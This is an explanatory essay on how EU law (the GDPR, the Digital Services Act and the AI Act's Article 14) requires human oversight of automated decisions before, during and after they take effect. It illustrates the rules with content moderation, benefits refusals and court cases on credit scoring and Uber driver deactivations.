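# Human oversight of automated decisions in EU law: before, during and after the decision

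## What human oversight means in EU law, and the points at which it can happen

Human oversight is the practice of keeping people in control of automated systems that make decisions or shape the decisions people make. Several EU laws require it, but they differ on which systems need it, who has to provide it, and whether a person must act before a decision takes effect or may do so afterwards.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a working definition of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under this definition, at least one human operator actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The operator needs proper training and enough authority to override the system. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions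 rather than serving as a formality. Much of the debate about human oversight concerns whether real arrangements meet this demanding standard.

Three regulations matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 governs online intermediaries, including social networks. A platform that restricts someone's content or account must send that person a statement of reasons explaining what it did and why. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, which the European Commission designates individually and which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems,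 meaning those in the categories it lists, and divides the work between the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority.

These laws apply side by side. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), in its recitals (the explanatory preamble), leaves intact people's GDPR rights over solely automated decisions and the DSA's rules on intermediary liability. Where one law has a gap, another may still apply.

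### A deleted post

Suppose a user of a large social network writes about abuse she received at a football match. She quotes the slur another spectator shouted at her and argues that the club should ban him. An automated system detects the slur, classifies the post as hate speech and deletes it within seconds.

This is an error in content moderation, the work a platform does to detect and handle content that is illegal or breaks its rules. Moderators, human or automated, can remove a post, make it less visible or suspend the account behind it. According to a transparency report covering Facebook and Instagram, quoted by the philosopher Frank Dietrich, the company removes millions of pieces of content and accounts every day, most of them automatically, and its software selects other cases for human review.

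Dietrich (2024), in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, explains how a mistake like this one happens. Human reviewers label a large set of posts as hateful or harmless. Software then finds statistical relationships between the wording of the posts and the labels, and uses them to classify posts that no reviewer has seen. Words that usually signal hate count heavily, so the software can misjudge people who use them ironically or to criticise them, or a minority group that has reclaimed an old insult as a greeting. A newer language model would probably classify our author's post correctly more often. But if a platform makes a million automated removals a day and one in a hundred is wrong, it still deletes ten thousand posts a day by mistake.

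A moderation system can act against a permitted post, as here (a wrongful removal, or false positive), or leave a forbidden post up (a missed violation, or false negative). Dietrich argues that both errors threaten free expression. A wrongful removal stops the author from speaking and her readers from hearing her, and a missed violation can frighten other people into not posting. The errors can also affect some groups more than others. If two hostile groups insult each other in different slang, and the training data contains mostly one group's slang, the system will delete that group's insults and leave the other's up. Reducing one type of error usually increases the other. If a platform makes its system more cautious about removing posts that contain slurs, our author's post will stay up, but so will more abuse.

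What human oversight would do for her depends on where the human comes in.

Under prior review, the system only proposes the deletion. A moderator reads the post first, sees that the slur is a quotation and leaves the post up. The author may never learn that a machine flagged it. This assumes that the moderator reads carefully and resists automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine.

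Under real-time oversight, the system deletes the post at once, but a person is watching it run and might notice that deletions involving this slur have jumped since the match. That person can then pause the system. This protects people who post later, but the author's post stays deleted unless someone also reverses the deletions already made.

With review on complaint, she has to start the process herself. The platform tells her about the deletion, and she objects. A person then reads the post for the first time and restores it, but the discussion she wanted to join may be over by then.

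System-wide monitoring might never lead anyone to review her post. Auditors examine a sample of deletions, perhaps together with users' complaints, find that the system removes too many quotations, and order the platform to retrain it. This helps the next person who quotes a slur to condemn it, but her own post stays deleted unless it was in the sample or she complained.

### Two lists, from 2019 and 2020

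The usual vocabulary for human oversight is older than the AI Act. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, set up by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", and under it the group distinguished three arrangements.

Human-in-the-loop is the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group wrote that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene while designers are building the system and to monitor its operation. Human-in-command, the broadest of the three, is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use the system, if at all. On a social network,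 a person in command might decide that software should not delete posts in a language it handles badly.

The expert group treated human oversight as one control among several, so intensive testing could make up for limited supervision (Griesel and Matschak 2025, *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*).

Writers apply the three labels differently. For Dietrich, a moderator who checks every deletion is in the loop, one who checks a selection is on the loop, and a team of experts that reviews the whole system at intervals is in command. In In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the firm Wardyński & Partners, keeps "in the loop" for processes that cannot finish without a person's active participation. By this definition, someone who sees every output in time to stop it, but whose approval the process does not need, is only on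 the loop. If the moderator is away from her desk, our author's post stays up where deletion needs her approval and comes down where she can only veto it.

Ten months after the guidelines came the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document with options for a future law. The Commission proposed human oversight as one of the requirements for high-risk applications and gave four forms that it could take:

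1. A person reviews and validates the output before it becomes effective. The Commission's example is the refusal of social security benefits, which only a human might be allowed to decide.
2. The output takes effect immediately, and a person can review it afterwards. An AI system may refuse an application for a credit card, provided that human review is possible later.
3. A person monitors the system while it operates and can intervene in real time or switch it off. A driverless car has a stop button, or some equivalent procedure, for when a human judges that it is not driving safely.
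4. Designers build limits into the system. A driverless car stops operating when visibility is so low that its sensors may become unreliable, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead.

The European Commission called this list non-exhaustive and did not rank its entries. The right type and degree of oversight would depend on the system's intended use and its effects on people. The EDPS (2026) has since given similar advice in its checklist on human intervention, calling for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepting lighter arrangements where it is low.

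I find the benefits claimant and the credit card applicant the most instructive examples in the list, because both are refused but a human is involved before the refusal in only one case.

The Commission did not explain why. Presumably a person without benefits cannot wait for a correction, whereas someone without a credit card can try another bank. A deleted post fits neither case well. The platform can restore it in full, but a post about Saturday's match is worth much less the following week.

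Each list also has a gap. The expert group had no obvious label for a person who re-examines a single decision because the individual concerned objects, and the Commission did not list people who periodically assess a system's overall record. Both kinds of oversight matter a great deal for platforms, so both lists are needed to cover all the options.

Some doubted that the law needed a new requirement. The White Paper mentioned feedback that existing legislation in many economic sectors did not specifically cover human oversight. The EDPS (2020) replied that the GDPR already did, specifically in Article 22 and more broadly through the principle of accountability. This is a fair point about systems that process personal data, but a weaker one about systems that do not. Article 22 also concerns decisions about individuals, which leaves open who should oversee the system as a whole.

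### What the AI Act took from them

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists things that overseers must be able to do, such as override an output or stop the system. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, it does not divide oversight into before, during and after. The AI Act's articles do not present ex-ante, real-time and ex-post oversight as a set of options, though the commentary can give the impression that they do. Wojdyło offers the three-way division as a personal reading of what the Act leaves open, and Dietrich takes the loop labels from the 2019 guidelines.

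The Act draws on the earlier texts but does not adopt them as a set of options to choose from. Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 refers to the group's seven principles and describes them as non-binding. Griesel and Matschak trace the idea to the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, which did not yet use the term "human oversight", and find the first detailed treatment in the expert group's work. Lawyers can therefore use the guidelines and the White Paper to interpret the Act, but a company does not break the law merely because it has nobody "on the loop".

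Authors also use terms such as "ex-ante" and "real-time" for different moments. In the EDPS's 2025 paper, "ex-ante" oversight happens before anyone deploys the system. For Wojdyło, it happens after the system has produced an output but before that output has any effect. The two conflict more sharply on "real-time" oversight, which the EDPS values because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Wojdyło uses the term for oversight that happens at the same time as the effect, too late to prevent it. The claim that real-time oversight prevents harm therefore depends on which meaning the writer intends.

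### When a person acts, and on what

The labels are less useful than asking when the person acts and whether that person acts on one decision or on the whole system.

| When the person acts | On one decision | On the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output takes effect | Prior review: a moderator approves the deletion of a post | Limits set at design: engineers bar the system from deleting certain kinds of post |
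| While the system runs | Real-time oversight: a supervisor overrides a single output | Real-time oversight: a supervisor pauses or stops the system |
| After the output has taken effect | Review on complaint: a person re-reads a deleted post because its author objected | System-wide monitoring: auditors assess samples and complaints, and order changes |

Real-time oversight takes up both columns because the same supervisor may intervene in a single case or in the whole system. The stop button in a driverless car ends one journey, while a stop button on a platform's moderation system would suspend automated deletion for everyone, including abusers. Pressing the second is therefore a much more serious decision.

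The bottom row causes most of the confusion, because people call both of its entries "ex-post". When the Commission wrote that human review of a credit card refusal must be possible afterwards, it meant that a person would look again at that applicant's case. When Dietrich defends "ex-post monitoring" of hate speech removal, he means that independent experts would periodically assess the system's overall activity. Someone could support either one and oppose the other. Review on complaint can restore the football post but leave the software unchanged, so it could delete the next similar post. Monitoring can lead to better software even if nobody reads the football post.

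Sampling shares features with both individual review and monitoring. Reviewers read individual posts, but they do so to learn how well the system performs. The EDPS notes that sampling is inherently retrospective and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. For the person who wrote a post, sampling belongs with monitoring, because she is not entitled to have her post sampled.

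A moderator may use a complaint to correct one deletion, and auditors may count the same complaint as evidence that the system mishandles quotations. Dietrich proposes using complaints as evidence in the periodic assessment and correcting obvious mistakes at once, but this procedure would not give every user a right to human review.

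## What the AI Act requires, and why it largely leaves content moderation out

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed rule on human oversight in EU law, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The second is that the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

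Software that assesses claims for public benefits is also on the list, so Article 14 covers the benefits claimant from the 2020 White Paper but not the person who wrote the deleted football post.

A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. That argument fails if the system profiles people, as a benefits system usually does.

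### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes. This wording doesn't single out real-time oversight, because a benefits system is in use while a caseworker considers its proposal and still in use when she reopens the claim a month later.

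Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that persist even though the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight is partly a backstop. "Prevent or minimise" also does not specify when oversight must happen. A person can prevent a wrongful refusal only by acting before it takes effect, but correcting it a week later can still limit the harm.

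Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a benefits system, the provider might build a screen showing which facts led to a proposed refusal, and leave the benefits office to ensure that a caseworker reads the file before the refusal goes out. The weakness of this split is that the provider may know little about the office. It may design an excellent screen without knowing that the office has only one caseworker for every four thousand claims, too few to read the files properly.

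Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The last column below is an interpretation.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | In a benefits office | Form of oversight it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | A caseworker knows that the system handles irregular incomes badly, and notices when refusals jump | Real-time oversight; system-wide monitoring |
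| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | She reads the file even when the proposed refusal looks plausible | Prior review; review on complaint |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She can tell what a risk score means and what it leaves out | Prior review; review on complaint |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants a claim that the system proposed to refuse, or undoes a refusal already sent | Prior review; review on complaint |
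| (e) Intervene in the operation or stop the system safely | A supervisor halts all automated refusals | Real-time oversight |

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the things it lists. The provider must therefore make oversight possible, but the paragraph doesn't specify when a person must act or in how many cases. Dietrich infers that the list sets out alternative ways of exercising oversight, and that which of them are needed will depend on the kind of system. That seems right for overriding and stopping the system, but it is harder to accept for the first three abilities on the list, because someone who doesn't understand the system or misreads its output can't sensibly override it.

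One benefits office could therefore have a caseworker approve every refusal, while another sends refusals automatically and has a team check them the next morning. Both could claim to comply with Article 14. The article does not rule out the second arrangement, but the office would struggle to show that it is proportionate when a refusal can leave someone without rent money.

Paragraph 5 is much stricter, and it is the only part of Article 14 that requires prior review. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a football club that scans faces at its gates for banned supporters, in a country where data protection law allows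 this, could not turn a fan away after only one steward had checked the match.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The strictest oversight rule in the Act may therefore bind a football club but not the police, although a false match can have far worse consequences for a suspect than losing a ticket. The rest of Article 14 still applies to police systems, and Article 26 forbids the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on a match from recorded footage.

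### The duties around it

Several other articles cover what Article 14 leaves out. Papers from 2024 often cite them by their draft numbers. Dietrich, for example, cites the article on post-market monitoring as Article 61, but it is Article 72 in the final Act.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment under Article 43. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes Articles 9 to 15, which include oversight and logging, as the core of that assessment. The provider carries it out alone for most systems listed in Annex III, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The law therefore does not require anyone independent to check in advance whether a caseworker can really override a benefits system.

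Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose AI model. Even a conscientious provider of such a system may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer who buys the system may then struggle to oversee software that its supplier doesn't fully understand.

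Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system may harm, how they will organise human oversight, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how they will handle complaints. The benefits office must therefore record in its assessment which oversight arrangement it has chosen.

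Once the system is running, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act aims to prevent. Article 26 does not specify how many cases an overseer must look at or how long to spend on each.

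Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs mostly help people who act after the decision. Someone re-examining a refusal needs to know what the system did, and auditors need records to sample. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also show who verified each match.

Article 72 comes closest to system-wide monitoring. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as those systems are in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within fifteen days after learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. But the company that built the system does the monitoring itself, whereas Dietrich wants independent experts to assess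 moderation systems.

Article 14(4)(d) of the Act enables an overseer to reverse a refusal, and Article 86 entitles the claimant to an explanation of the part the system played in the decision. But the Act does not entitle her to have a person decide her case again. For that, she has to rely on other law, chiefly the GDPR.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), 423 members voted for the Omnibus, 57 voted against and 174 abstained.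 The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, from the classification rules in Article 6 to the impact assessment in Article 27. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are outside these sections, and the European Union did not expressly postpone them. However, they have little effect before December 2027 because they concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not yet apply.

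For some systems the wait will be much longer. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool without Article 14 features in 2029, if the first copy went on sale in time and the design has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so the benefits claimant may have to wait until then.

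The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 alone but changed some of its surroundings:

- For regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.
- Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" the AI literacy of their staff, where the original Act required them to ensure it as far as they could. The stricter demand for competent overseers in Article 26 stands.
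- A deployer can reuse parts of its GDPR data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment.
- The Commission will issue guidance and a voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, in place of a binding template.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this. Whether or not the demands are excessive, she has a point about the lack of change on human oversight. Companies have sixteen more months to comply, but the text is as open-ended as before.

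### Guidelines, a missing standard and Spain's guide

Official guidance could narrow the text, but little exists. The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply is to follow. The final version was due by the end of 2026. The Omnibus confirms that the Commission must also write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, and on the deployer's duties in Article 26. None of these guidelines will be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission's view.

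The relevant European standard, provisionally numbered prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. In December 2025 prEN 18229-1 was still under development, and in July 2026 the EU was still citing the late arrival of standards as a reason for the postponement.

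The most concrete official text on Article 14 so far is a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI. It gives two worked examples, and in both the agency wants a person to approve each output. In the first, a system proposes an amount of aid for a family, and a public official checks it against the family's circumstances before deciding. In the second, a smart insulin pump proposes a dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient fills the pump.

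AESIA also describes what a company would have to build and write down:

1. The deployer decides how much autonomy the system will have and documents the choice. The provider builds the controls that this choice needs, including a way to switch the system off at once.
2. The system records both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided. An auditor can then see how often people depart from the machine.
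3. The provider may add a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error and enter the correct one.
4. Everyone who works with the system receives training, followed by an assessment of what they have learned.

The forced-error test is probably the most useful idea in the guide because it shows whether a particular doctor catches planted errors. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and a provider might try to meet that requirement with a warning in the manual.

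AESIA is stricter than the Act on timing. It usually recommends human validation of each action in high-risk uses, even where the volume is high, and it advises against letting outputs take effect first because the harm may be difficult to reverse. Yet it accepts that high volume often makes it impossible to intervene in every action, and it doesn't explain what the deployer of a high-risk system should do in that case. Some insulin pumps already on the market, for example, adjust the dose every few minutes, and no doctor could approve each adjustment. Under Article 14, a manufacturer could argue that alarms, fixed dose limits and a stop button are the proportionate measures for such a device. AESIA's approach suits the aid system much better, because a family can usually wait a few days for an official to read the file.

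### Why content moderation is not on the list

None of the eight areas in Annex III mentions content moderation. The nearest entry is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, examines how the Commission's draft guidelines interpret this point. Under the guidelines, a system is covered only if the provider specifically intends it to affect voters' choices or turnout and people are directly exposed to its output. The Commission therefore excludes general recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees, even though it accepts that they can influence political opinions in practice.

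An ordinary hate speech filter falls outside point 8(b) for the same reason, since its purpose is to enforce rules about abuse. EPD wants the Commission to clarify that the point covers moderation and recommender systems specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. Even then, a filter that only deletes posts might not meet the exposure condition, because readers never see what it removed.

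In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to Annex III, but the Council and Parliament dropped the addition in their final negotiations. The proposal concerned software that recommends posts, so it does not show that lawmakers considered moderation and rejected it, as people sometimes suggest. Recommendation and moderation overlap where a platform makes a post less visible, but a system that deletes posts would have stayed outside Annex III even if the addition had been kept.

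According to Recital 118 of the Act, AI systems and models embedded in very large online platforms come under the DSA's framework for managing risk. Companies that comply with that framework should be presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This presumption is weaker than an exemption, because recitals guide interpretation but do not create rules, and because it matters only where the AI Act imposes a duty. Even without Recital 118, Article 14 would not apply to content moderation, because Annex III does not list it.

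The Omnibus links the two laws more closely. It makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems that are part of very large platforms, at least where the platform's corporate group provides them. According to a recital, the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

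Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risks are at least as great as those of the uses already listed. A system that deletes posts about football does not obviously belong to any of these areas. The Commission could argue that moderating political speech falls under "democratic processes", or that a social network is an essential private service, but either reading would stretch the words. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a ninth area. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must consider whether the list needs new areas.

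### Should deleting hate speech count as high-risk?

Dietrich thinks lawmakers should make that amendment. He argues that the largest social networks have become a "quasi-public forum". So many people now argue and inform themselves there that the right to free expression should apply, even though private companies own the space. Wrongful removals and missed violations both threaten that right, and he considered the risk of such errors relatively high in the systems of 2024. Articles 7 and 14 of the Act base strict regulation on threats to health, safety and fundamental rights. Because automated deletion threatens a fundamental right, Dietrich concludes that it belongs among the high-risk uses.

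Dietrich's argument is strong on the kind of harm but weaker on its size. Article 7 requires a comparison with the uses already on the list, and losing one post matters much less than losing a benefit or a job. He says something similar later in the paper, when he defends a form of oversight that lets some wrongful deletions stand. Most users, he writes, will be affected only occasionally and arbitrarily, and will still have ample opportunity to speak. He can't easily excuse the errors this way and also maintain that the risk to each user is high. His better argument is that a filter's combined errors can push a group out of public debate if they fall mostly on that group, even if each deletion looks trivial.

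The main reply is that the DSA already governs moderation. Besides the statement of reasons, it requires platforms to handle complaints. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce risks to free expression and undergo independent audits. Dietrich does not discuss the DSA. His examples of complaint procedures are an older German law on illegal content and the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review some of its moderation decisions. Article 7 gives the reply some legal support, because the Commission must consider how far existing EU law already prevents the risk or offers redress. It must also consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, and a platform can reverse a removal by restoring the post.

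This reply works best for the platforms that Recital 118 covers. The DSA's risk assessments and audits apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and small companies do not have to run an internal complaint system. The DSA also regulates the platform, whereas Article 14 regulates whoever builds the software. Suppose a company sells the same hate speech filter to two hundred local forums. If the filter gives no explanation for its decisions and has no usable override, each forum has to work around those flaws itself. Listing moderation in Annex III would put the Article 14 duty on the seller, the only one who can fix the design.

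Listing moderation would do less for the person who wrote the football post. The filter would need logs and a way to stop it, and the platform would have to appoint trained overseers. But Article 14 requires oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the platform could still delete first and check later. If regulators instead applied AESIA's recommendation to moderation, a person would have to approve every deletion. Dietrich considers that impossible on the largest networks, so his proposal to list moderation depends on regulators reading Article 14 more loosely than AESIA does.

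## The case for human approval before a decision takes effect

Some decisions do damage that a later correction can't repair. If a ride-hailing app closes a driver's account by mistake and reopens it three weeks later, the driver has still lost three weeks of fares and may be behind on rent. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. A survey in Texas can't give an error rate for Europe, but it suggests that many suspended workers lose income over something they did not do.

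Prior review also helps people who would never complain. A traveller stopped by border police may not know that software picked her out from her booking data. People who do know must still work out what happened, find the right form and wait. If a person must check the decision first, a claimant who writes the language badly gets the same check as a lawyer, and the work falls on the organisation that saves money by automating.

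Another argument for human approval concerns who is responsible for the decision. In his speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, François Biltgen, a judge at the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), discusses a 2006 case that long predates the GDPR (Biltgen, 2024). Spanish officials had turned away two Algerians, both married to Spanish citizens, because German authorities had entered alerts about them in a shared border database without giving reasons. The Court held that Spain had to verify for itself that these people posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, warned that a country which adopts an alert automatically hands the decision to whoever entered it, and repeats the breach if the alert was unlawful. Her warning applies more strongly to software, because Spain could at least have asked Germany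 for its reasons.

Human approval adds to accountability because a person has considered the particular case and can explain the outcome. The law doesn't need an approver to impose a fine, since a company can be liable for what its software does whether or not an employee approved it.

A harder problem for the argument from irreversible harm is that waiting for a person can also cause irreversible harm. If a moderator takes six hours to review a post that gives out a woman's home address, her stalker may already have read it. Prior review protects the person an automated decision would go against, but the delay may harm someone else.

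### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Article 22 is the closest thing EU law has to a general rule of prior review. Under its first paragraph, people have the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency in the case, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

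1. There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court reads it broadly. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, in which software uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's work performance, finances, health or behaviour.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a state benefit has legal effects, and the refusal of a loan can affect someone just as much.

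The Court held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it. It rejected the reading, which the word "right" might suggest, that a company can automate freely until somebody objects. On that reading, the article would only provide for review on complaint.

Under paragraph 2, an organisation may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Paragraph 4 narrows these exceptions for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. The decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with safeguards.

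Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court expects the same minimum from any national law that authorises automated decisions.

Article 22 therefore makes prior human review the default, but when an exception applies, the review may come after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. A bank that can show that instant automated decisions are necessary for its credit card contracts may refuse an applicant first and have a human review the refusal later, much as the Commission envisaged in its 2020 White Paper. How much prior review Article 22 secures depends on how broad the exceptions are.

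The user whose football post was deleted would have trouble using it. Software alone deleted her post, which satisfies the first two conditions, but she would have to show that losing one post affects her as significantly as losing a loan. A shopkeeper who sells through her account and finds it permanently closed has a much better claim. In both cases, the platform could reply that it can't perform its contract with hundreds of millions of users without automation.

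### When a score is already the decision

A woman identified in the judgment as OQ applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the others did. OQ asked to see her data and to have some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

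The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on this description to decide whether the score was a decision. For another kind of score, a national court would first have to find out how people use it in practice.

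The Court mainly worried that Article 22 could be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The judgment concerns two separate companies, but its reasoning also applies to a single office where a caseworker nearly always accepts what the software proposes. It would be odd if an employer could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to approve those proposals without reviewing them.

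But "almost all cases" is an awkward test, because a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether anyone checked the decisions. Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office confirm 98 of every 100 refusals that the system proposes. They may be reading nothing, or reading every file carefully and finding that the system is right 98 times. To find out which, a court would have to look at how long the caseworkers spend on a file, what they can see and whether they are free to disagree, or somebody would have to plant errors to see whether the caseworkers catch them, as the Spanish agency AESIA suggests.

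A later case dealt with what the person is entitled to know. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Advocate General's opinion, which Biltgen summarises, was that the firm need not hand over its algorithm but must explain the method, the criteria and their weight in terms the customer could understand. The Court ruled similarly in February 2025 and left authorities and courts to weigh any trade secrets against the customer's rights. The ruling protects the customer, but an employee who has to approve such a refusal needs much the same information, because without it she can only trust the score or guess.

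### Humans who only sign

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal on suspicion of fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspected fraud, and that specialist staff in Kraków then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

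The appeal court disagreed, concluding that the human contribution was little more than symbolic and that the decisions were therefore solely automated in the sense of Article 22. Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side. In the Ola case, the court ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions.

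Having a second person sign did not help Uber, because the company had to prove that the people signing knew enough to reach a different conclusion. Whether reviewers know enough to disagree is also relevant when judging the AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a simpler case, where it found that no human was involved in decisions to block drivers' accounts. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when they suspected fraud or found ratings too low, and permanently blocked them if ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete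 absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Reuters (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed.

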